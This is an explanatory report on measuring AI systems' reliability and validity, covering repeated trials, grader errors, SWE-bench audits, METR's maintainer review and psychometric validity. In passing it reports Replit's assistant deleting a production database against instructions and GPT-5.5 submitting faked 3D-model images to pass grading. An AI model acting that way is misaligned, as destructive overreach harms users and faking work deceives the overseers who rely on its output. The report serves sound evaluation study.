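| | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all ten times |
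|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic assistant | 80% | almost 100% | 10.7% |
| Steady assistant | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Unless staff can review several drafts and keep the best, the steady assistant is better, because the association can find out which questions it gets wrong and send those to a person.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 507 business tasks in which each agent attempted every task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its attempts and passed 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times. An agent with a 58.3% chance on every task would pass only about 0.002% of them all 20 times, so GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the steady type. It ranked fifth for average success but second for passing tasks every time. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.6% of them every time.

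Models with nearly identical average success rates can also differ in how consistently they pass the same task. On 73 tasks about aircraft emergencies in *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), qwen3.7-max succeeded in 58.9% of runs and gemini-3.5-flash in 59.4%. But qwen3.7-max passed 50.7% of the tasks in all three runs, while gemini-3.5-flash passed only 42.5%.

Evaluators who run each task once can't see how much results vary between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran tasks that already had a recorded score. Recorded successes tended to get worse and recorded failures tended to get better, so the average barely changed. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in five reruns, only 12 passed every time. A developer who promises customers that a system can do every task it passed in the first run will therefore disappoint some of them.

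Consistency isn't enough by itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. The steady assistant would score 1, the maximum, and the erratic one 0.36, but an assistant that failed every task every time would also score 1. The paper tested 15 models on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

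Even 20 successes out of 20 on a single task are modest evidence, because by the same calculation as before they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the software only just meets this target, testers running one copy in real time should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. A target this strict can be reasonable, because even one catastrophic failure per billion hours means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and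 Strigini mention.

Fixing bugs found during testing doesn't make the method work. The most frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

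Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If the flight software needed only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would fall to 1.32 years. An assistant that answers text messages is closer to this exception than to a flight controller, since its developers can run 30,000 messages overnight on parallel copies. But they lack 30,000 new messages from the operational profile with the right answers attached. An adviser who took five minutes to work out each answer would need 2,500 hours. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same shift in conventional software, where cheap computing makes very long tests feasible and the limit becomes how far anyone can trust the test equipment and whatever determines the right answers.

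Having a second model check the first can help much less than their individual failure rates suggest, because both may fail on the same hard messages. If each fails on 1% of messages and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1 message in 10,000. But suppose all the failures fall on the hardest 2% of messages, where each model has a separate 50% chance of failing. Each still fails on 1% of messages overall, but both fail on 1 in 200, which is 50 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini report this pattern from experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same problem. The second program helped, but much less than it would have if the failures were independent.

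### What prior evidence can add

The 3/*n* bound doesn't use anything the association knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis includes that knowledge by starting with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates (the prior) and updating it on the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first try a prior that represents ignorance, by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After a failure-free period of *t*₀ hours, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is then

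*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 is about 9%. The equivalent calculation for separate tests gives almost the same answer. Someone who knew nothing about the assistant's reliability and then saw it pass 300 messages should expect only about an even chance that it will get the next 300 all right.

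A stronger prior gives a stronger conclusion, but most of the strength then comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude, after a test of only 1,000 hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. The observer can reach this conclusion by starting with a belief that the chance is 45.8%, which the test then raises by about four percentage points.

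The prior could be based on evidence, such as the record of an earlier version or of other products from the same developer. If five products from a developer have all met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, the probability that the sixth will is 6/7. That is useful to know, but it leaves a 1/7 chance that the sixth will miss its target, which is far higher than one in a billion. It also assumes that the sixth product resembles the other five, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. A new language model may have little in common with its predecessor besides the name, so the old version's record could be a poor guide.

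Bayesian methods are more useful for modest claims. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that informative priors are especially valuable when no test has failed, partly because different "ignorance" priors can lead to conflicting advice. It also warns that cautious upper bounds may lead to poor decisions when people later treat them as best estimates. If the association plans for errors on 1% of messages because 300 tests couldn't rule out that rate, it may reject an assistant that would have served tenants better than its current phone line.

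None of this sets a universal limit on what testers can demonstrate. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that others had credited them with fixed limits such as 1 in 10,000, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

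When tests can't show that software is reliable enough, designers can rely on it less. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which a safety assessment can never claim that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection must therefore also have separate safety mechanisms. For the benefits assistant, the equivalent might be a rule that an adviser reviews every "no" before the tenant gives up on the claim.

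### Rare failures that cost a great deal

So far this section has counted every failure the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An average success rate would count the deletion as one failed task, the same as a formatting error.

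Suppose the association can choose between two benefits assistants. The cautious one gets 3% of messages wrong, always by sending a tenant to an adviser unnecessarily, which costs £5. The confident one gets only 1% wrong. Nine tenths of its errors also cost £5, but in the rest it tells an entitled tenant not to claim, and the tenant loses £1,200. Over 10,000 messages, the cautious assistant makes 300 errors, which cost £1,500 in total. The confident assistant makes 100 errors, which cost £12,450, about eight times as much, although its score is two percentage points higher.

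The choice of weights matters as much as the decision to use them. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation),

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high harm. If every error counts as a violation, with the £5 errors as low harm and the £1,200 errors as high, the cautious assistant scores 0.9925 and the confident one 0.9968. The confident assistant wins again, because the scale treats a £1,200 loss as only four times as bad as a £5 one. An agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averaging hides such risks. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it as a breach of a hard constraint.

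Weighting errors by cost also requires having seen the costly ones. The confident assistant makes a £1,200 error once in 1,000 messages, so there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 contains none. The association would then see only a few cheap errors and pick the wrong assistant. A sample of 300 with no costly errors only supports a rate below 1%, which still allows losses of up to £120,000 per 10,000 messages.

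Testers need far fewer messages if they know which kinds are dangerous. In the repairs example, suppose that 1 message in 500 reports a smell of gas. A random sample of 300 messages will more often than not contain no gas reports. But if the testers collect 300 real gas reports and the agent handles every one correctly, its failure rate on gas reports is probably below 1%, or less than 1 mishandled gas report per 50,000 messages of all kinds. Random sampling would need about 150,000 messages to support the same claim. This method works only for dangers that somebody has thought to list, and the association needs reliable records to know that gas reports make up 1 message in 500.

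## When the automatic grader and the customer disagree

The calculations about sampling assumed a grader that makes no mistakes. In the tap task, the grader checks the new job in the database. Suppose the agent books the plumber for Thursday but tells the tenant Friday. The trial passes because the database entry is correct, but the tenant is out when the plumber arrives. This is a **false pass**, an answer that the grader accepts although it does not meet the need. Graders can also reject answers that do meet the need. For example, a program that looks for slots starting after four would reject a visit at exactly four, which might have suited the tenant.

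If the grader passes some bad answers, a run with no recorded failures supports a weaker bound on the system's true failure rate, *p*. If it passes a share *f* of them, the recorded failure rate is *p*(1 − *f*), so *n* tests with no recorded failures support only the claim that *p* is below 3/(*n*(1 − *f*)). For 300 passes, that bound is 2% if *f* is 0.5 and 10% if *f* is 0.9. Running more tests tightens the bound, but someone has to read the answers that passed to find *f*.

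Some of the best evidence comes from programming, because software projects have both automatic tests and people who decide whether to accept a change.

### How SWE-bench scores a code change

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. Each project keeps its code in a repository on the website GitHub, where users report problems as "issues". A developer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the software. The makers of SWE-bench collected merged pull requests from twelve Python projects, choosing ones that had fixed an issue and also changed the project's tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe how each task works:

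1. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It doesn't get the human fix or the tests that will grade it.
2. The model edits the code to produce a patch.
3. The evaluators apply the patch and run two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code because of the bug, and should pass once the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests already worked and should keep working.
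4. The patch passes if every test in both groups passes.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers screened for unclear issues and unfair tests. After its release in August 2024, scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

The developer who fixed the bug usually wrote the tests, and a different fix can go wrong in places that developer had no reason to check. The grader also runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request touched. Brand and Denain mention research in which the researchers ran the whole test suite and found that some passing patches had broken other parts of the software.

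Tests also can't detect a fault that leaves the program's current behaviour unchanged. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project where the task was to send every warning through a new function, LOG_WARNING. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each. The maintainer's criteria treat this fault as a reason to block the model's change.

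### What share of the passes is acceptable

Let *a* be the share of answers that are truly acceptable, *s* the chance that an acceptable answer passes, and *f* the chance that an unacceptable one passes. The pass rate is *sa* + *f*(1 − *a*), and the share of passing answers that are acceptable is

*sa* / (*sa* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

If 40 of a system's 100 answers are acceptable to the customer, and the automatic grader passes 38 of those and 30 of the other 60, the suite reports a score of 68%. But only 38 of the 68 passing answers, or 56%, are acceptable.

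A pass from the same grader is more reliable when the system is better. If 80% of the answers were acceptable, 86% would pass, and 88% of those that passed would be acceptable. If only 10% were acceptable, more than half would still pass, and fewer than one in five of those would be acceptable.

A higher score can also come from a higher *f*. A new version of the system might write no more acceptable answers than the old one but be better at satisfying tests, so that *f* rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Its score would then rise from 68% to 80%, while the acceptable share of its passes would fall to 47.5%. This is a concern when developers train a model against tests like those in the suite.

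The remedy is for people to review a random sample of the passes and another of the failures. Reviewing even 100 passes would estimate the 56% figure to within about 10 points, enough to show that something is badly wrong.

### METR's study of maintainers

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran this kind of check on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each change or request revisions, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed.

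The main analysis used only changes that had passed the tests, and assumed that maintainers would have rejected all the others. To check this assumption, the maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 issues. They found that a valid fix had failed the tests on only one issue.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% acceptance would get 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below SWE-bench scores, compared with 35 points before it.

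Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers accepted about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. On METR's assumption about failed changes, *f* would be about 0.36, so more than a third of the unacceptable changes would have passed the tests. The adjustment is arguably generous because it corrects for good changes that maintainers rejected by mistake but not for bad ones they accepted by mistake.

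Fussiness about finishing touches doesn't seem to explain all of the gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results. METR also asked the maintainers to rate, as a percentage, how close each change was to being mergeable. The human changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them reached 80% or more. When METR counted any change that reached 80% as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

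Some rejections were for code quality, such as verbose code or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the reported problem. A customer who never reads the code might not care about its quality until someone has to change it, but would certainly care about the other two problems. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes also failed to fix the problem. Claude 4 Opus mostly replaced changes that failed the tests with working but badly written code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

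METR cautions that its study doesn't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt, without the chance to revise after feedback that human contributors normally get, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, part of the difference between projects could come from how strict an individual reviewer was.

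The evidence on whether the gap is growing is weak. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be growing, shrinking or holding steady.

METR also estimated the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers, although both figures rely on extrapolation. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a comment from Joel Becker, one of the researchers, that capabilities double every three to six months, so even tenfold gaps close fast. At that pace a sevenfold gap would take 8 to 17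 months to close, but a buyer needs to know what the system can do now.

### Good work that the tests reject

METR found one unfairly graded issue out of 27, but OpenAI found a far higher share among the hardest tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a good solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task description never requested.

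One task asks the model to add support for type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function named get_annotation, a name the original developer chose and the issue doesn't mention. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails with an import error. In another task, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the model sees the description of only one. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

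OpenAI picked tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It does mean that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty, compared with the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated the year before. If fair attempts at those 82 tasks nearly always fail, a good programmer could expect to score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

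A model can pass faulty tests like these by remembering details of the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A capable programmer who had never seen the project would have failed those tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

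That recommendation lasted five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (dated to July 2026 by Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*) estimates that about 30% of the successor's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The reviewers found overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so the automatic audit may have missed many of the false passes.

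The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. OpenAI didn't publish which tasks are broken, as Ganhotra points out, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the scores without them.

These audits also suggest that METR's 24-point gap may be somewhat smaller than reported. If 16% of the tasks in its sample rejected good fixes, and every model wrote an acceptable fix for each of them, the gap would shrink to about 8 points. Both assumptions are extreme, and a gap remains even under them, so it is probably real.

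A grader's false passes and false failures can also cancel out in the pass rate. Suppose 40% of answers are acceptable, and the grader passes 70% of the acceptable answers and 20% of the unacceptable ones. The pass rate is then 40%, which equals the share of acceptable answers, but 30% of the answers that pass are unacceptable. That score might be good enough for someone who only compares models, but anyone who ships every answer that passes would be shipping many bad ones.

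### The evidence on 2026 models

FrontierCode is the closest thing to a repeat of METR's study with current models. It is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what would make them refuse a change. Tests and model graders, rather than the maintainers themselves, apply these criteria to each model's patch, so FrontierCode has its own *s* and *f*.

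Lu and colleagues describe sensible ways to improve automatic grading. Each task author tries to pass the grader with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the grader rejects it. When a model writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original broken code, where they ought to fail. Another model adapts the reference tests to whatever function names the solution uses, which would have let the type-hint fixes pass.

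In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A patch that breaks a blocking rule gets zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the remaining points, so the share of mergeable patches is at least as high as the score and could be much higher. The tasks are also larger than most of those in SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark comes from a company that sells a competing product. The results suggest that the best models still often fall short of maintainers' standards, but they can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed.

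Counting merges in real projects is an alternative to automatic grading, though it may not avoid all the problems of grading. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied a 19-day period in June when a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

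This does not prove that benchmark gains are worthless. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge that only the author approved is weak evidence that a customer would accept the work. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were also already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the merge rate had little room to improve.

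### Suites graded by people

Another approach is to ask people in the relevant profession to judge finished work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of office work from nine sectors of the US economy. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the index's July results.

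| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations, with 220 public | 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture and animation |
| Time a professional needs | About 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) |
| Graders' question | Is the model's work better or worse than an expert's? | Would a reasonable client accept this work? |
| Best score | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 16.1% accepted (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

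The GDPval figure comes from experts who compared unlabelled pieces of work, spending over an hour on each comparison. It's more than a year old and a poor guide to current models. Such figures go out of date quickly. In October 2025, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, below the more recent scores of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%). Fable 5's lead partly reflects its budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others. The export controls also interrupted its run after 218 projects, but it would still have led with 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

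Some of the difference between the two suites comes from the questions their graders were asked. A model's work can lose to an expert's and still be good enough for a client to accept. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, those experts most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the original expert's. In about 29% of their verdicts, they judged it unfit for use or worse, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, as with a wrong diagnosis. In 23%, they preferred the model's work.

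Two GDPval experts grading the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. These rates are close, but they don't show which way the errors go. If the experts' disagreements are mostly random, they tend to average out over hundreds of tasks, while a lenient grader's errors all push the score up.

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety calibrated AI judges on older models and then tried them on newer ones. According to 新智元, the judges got the ranking roughly right but overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three, which would turn GPT-5.5's score of 6.3% into almost 19%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and the only way to detect this was to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry.

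Other human standards are stricter. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's rubric. A report that meets two thirds of the requirements may still be useless, so this score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the jobs. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

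Expert graders also pass faulty work, since some faults only appear when somebody uses it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had made to speed up software. When measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. More generally, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) found that the odds of a merged change later needing fixes were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human ones.

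Checking is also slow. In GDPval, an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review work that would have taken 404 minutes to do. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the experts. But if an expert reviews everything and redoes whatever isn't better than human work, the whole process is only 1.12 times faster. People keep building automatic graders because a good one would save most of that review time.

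Even a perfect grader can only judge how well a system did the task it was given. GDPval's prompts contain the full context, and the suite leaves out work that depends on conversation, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Most customers' requests are more like the shortened prompts that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, which were 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out what it needed.

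## From the test to the conditions of use

GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI's researchers shortened the prompts, which changed just one feature of the test. In real use, many features change at once. Tenants write differently from the developers who invented the test messages, the office revises its procedures, and nobody announces an evaluation. A buyer can learn about use from a score only as far as performance in the test carries over to these conditions. Psychologists have worked on this kind of inference for about a century, because they also use tests to judge things they can't observe directly. People who evaluate AI systems have borrowed much of the psychologists' vocabulary.

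### What a mathematics score supports

Suppose a model solves 15 out of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider two conclusions from this result: that the model can accurately answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second conclusion needs far more evidence. Whether a score is "valid" therefore depends on what someone concludes from it.

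Say a college wants the model to write answer sheets for its linear algebra exams. The college could look for several kinds of evidence that the olympiad score is relevant.

**Content validity** is how well a test covers the subject matter of the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues find it fairly reasonable to infer ability in linear algebra from olympiad performance, because they think olympiad problems often involve linear algebra techniques. This seems generous, since the problems come from school-level algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, and a contestant can win a gold medal without knowing what an eigenvalue is.

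**Criterion validity** is agreement with a standard that people already accept. The college could give ten models both the olympiad problems and last year's exam, and ask its lecturers to mark the answers. If the models that do well on one also do well on the other, the olympiad score is a usable substitute for the exam. **Predictive validity** is criterion validity for later results, such as marks on next summer's exam.

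**Ecological validity** is how closely the test resembles the real setting. The college may send photographed pages with misprints and want each step explained at the level of the lectures, while a benchmark usually uses clean text and may check only the final answer.

If good evidence of these kinds shows that the olympiad score reliably predicts exam marks, the college can use the score even while psychologists disagree about whether it reflects reasoning or pattern recognition. The claim about expert-level reasoning can't be supported this way, because there is no agreed exam in reasoning to compare the score with. Reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that people can only measure indirectly.

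The claim about reasoning therefore needs **construct validity**, which means that the test measures what it is said to measure. The scores should rise and fall with other measures of reasoning, such as an expert's judgment after questioning the model about its proofs. They shouldn't depend much on other things, such as how many similar problems were in the training data. To test for this, an evaluator could change the names and numbers in the problems and see whether the score drops. If reasoning has several parts, such as finding a proof and checking it, the results should also reflect that structure.

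Psychologists interpret such results with a map of how abilities relate to each other and to test scores, which they call a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that no explicit map of this kind exists for AI. A teenager who solves olympiad problems can almost certainly also count the chairs in a room, but we can't assume that human patterns like this hold for models. The model may still reason very well, but the score isn't enough to establish that.

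Salaudeen and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Decide whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on an exam, or about a construct.
2. Check whether the test measures that same thing or something else.
3. If it measures something else, decide whether the score supports the claim directly or only by way of a construct.

A claim about what the test measures mainly needs evidence that the tasks cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about something else that can be measured, criterion validity matters most. A claim that involves a construct also needs construct validity.

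GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts. A system's score is decent evidence of its accuracy on similar questions. But the benchmark's makers offered no evidence that the score predicts later performance on other specialist exams, and it is unclear how well the score distinguishes reasoning from recall.

The claim that the benefits assistant answers tenants' messages correctly is about something measurable, and the 300 invented messages measure nearly the same thing. The association could check the difference by having an adviser mark a few hundred real conversations. The claim that the assistant understands the benefits system is about a construct, and would be much harder to establish. The association doesn't need that claim, and buyers should usually replace claims about understanding with claims about measurable performance when they can.

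The evidence a buyer should demand also depends on the stakes, so the same score could justify using a model in a puzzle game but not in a hospital. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend fixing the acceptable risk before looking at the evidence, marking where the evidence is weak, and asking for more where errors could do more harm. They also want experts and the people responsible for the risk to review the decision, and the decision-makers to publish their reasons.

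### How 445 benchmarks measure up

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers support their claims. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that matched their search for language model benchmarks. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its makers concluded.

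| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Choose at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Use statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Present evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |

About one benchmark in five had no definition of what it measured. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers argued that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and some of those arguments were weak.

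These judgments are only moderately reliable. When two reviewers separately coded 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including many of those used in announcements of new models.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the property precisely, including what it leaves out.
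- Measure only that property, and check whether other demands, such as a strict answer format, affect the score.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Prepare for test questions leaking into training data.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Study the errors to see whether they come from the property or from something else.
- Justify the benchmark's validity, with reasons for the choice of tasks and scoring.

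Their worked example is GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but find the link to "logical reasoning" less clear, partly because a model can also fail through poor reading comprehension.

A collection of sound benchmarks can still leave large gaps. Caban cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the model capabilities listed for the EU AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% was about the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% about reliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight or self-replication, so even excellent results across the whole collection would give a regulator no evidence about either.

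### When the users are different people

The best-known case of test results failing to carry over to a new population predates current language models. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, sold a model that warned staff when a patient was at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

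In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. It flagged only 183 septic patients whom doctors hadn't treated in time.

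Wong and colleagues tested the model on different patients from Epic's and also defined sepsis differently. At the same university, Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) later counted only the predictions made before doctors began to act on a suspicion of sepsis, and found that the model did about as well as guessing. It had apparently learned partly from the doctors' own orders. Predictions based on those orders look like foresight in old records, but on a ward they repeat what doctors already suspect. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

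Testing language-model agents with simulated users raises a similar problem. Caban describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations overestimated the agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. The simulated customers were also politer than real ones and asked more questions.

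Speakers of African American Vernacular English had lower success rates than speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations predicted their results less accurately. The gaps grew with age, and speakers of Indian English showed a similar pattern. If this holds for the repair agent, a suite that uses simulated tenants will be least informative about the tenants the agent serves worst.

### Systems that score alike and behave differently

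Two systems can also do equally well on a test but behave differently for the same users. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to underspecification, which means that the training data and the test don't determine which of many possible solutions the training process will find.

One of their illustrations is an epidemic. In a simple model, each infected person infects *β* others per day at first, and a share *γ* of infected people recover each day, so early cases grow at a rate of *β* − *γ*. If the observed rate is 0.2, *β* = 0.3 and *γ* = 0.1 fit the data perfectly, but so do *β* = 0.6 and *γ* = 0.4, and more data from the first week couldn't settle which pair is right. Yet each early case leads to *β*/*γ* further cases in total, which is 3 with the first pair and 1.5 with the second.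 If nothing changes, the disease eventually reaches about 94% of the population with the first pair and 58% with the second.

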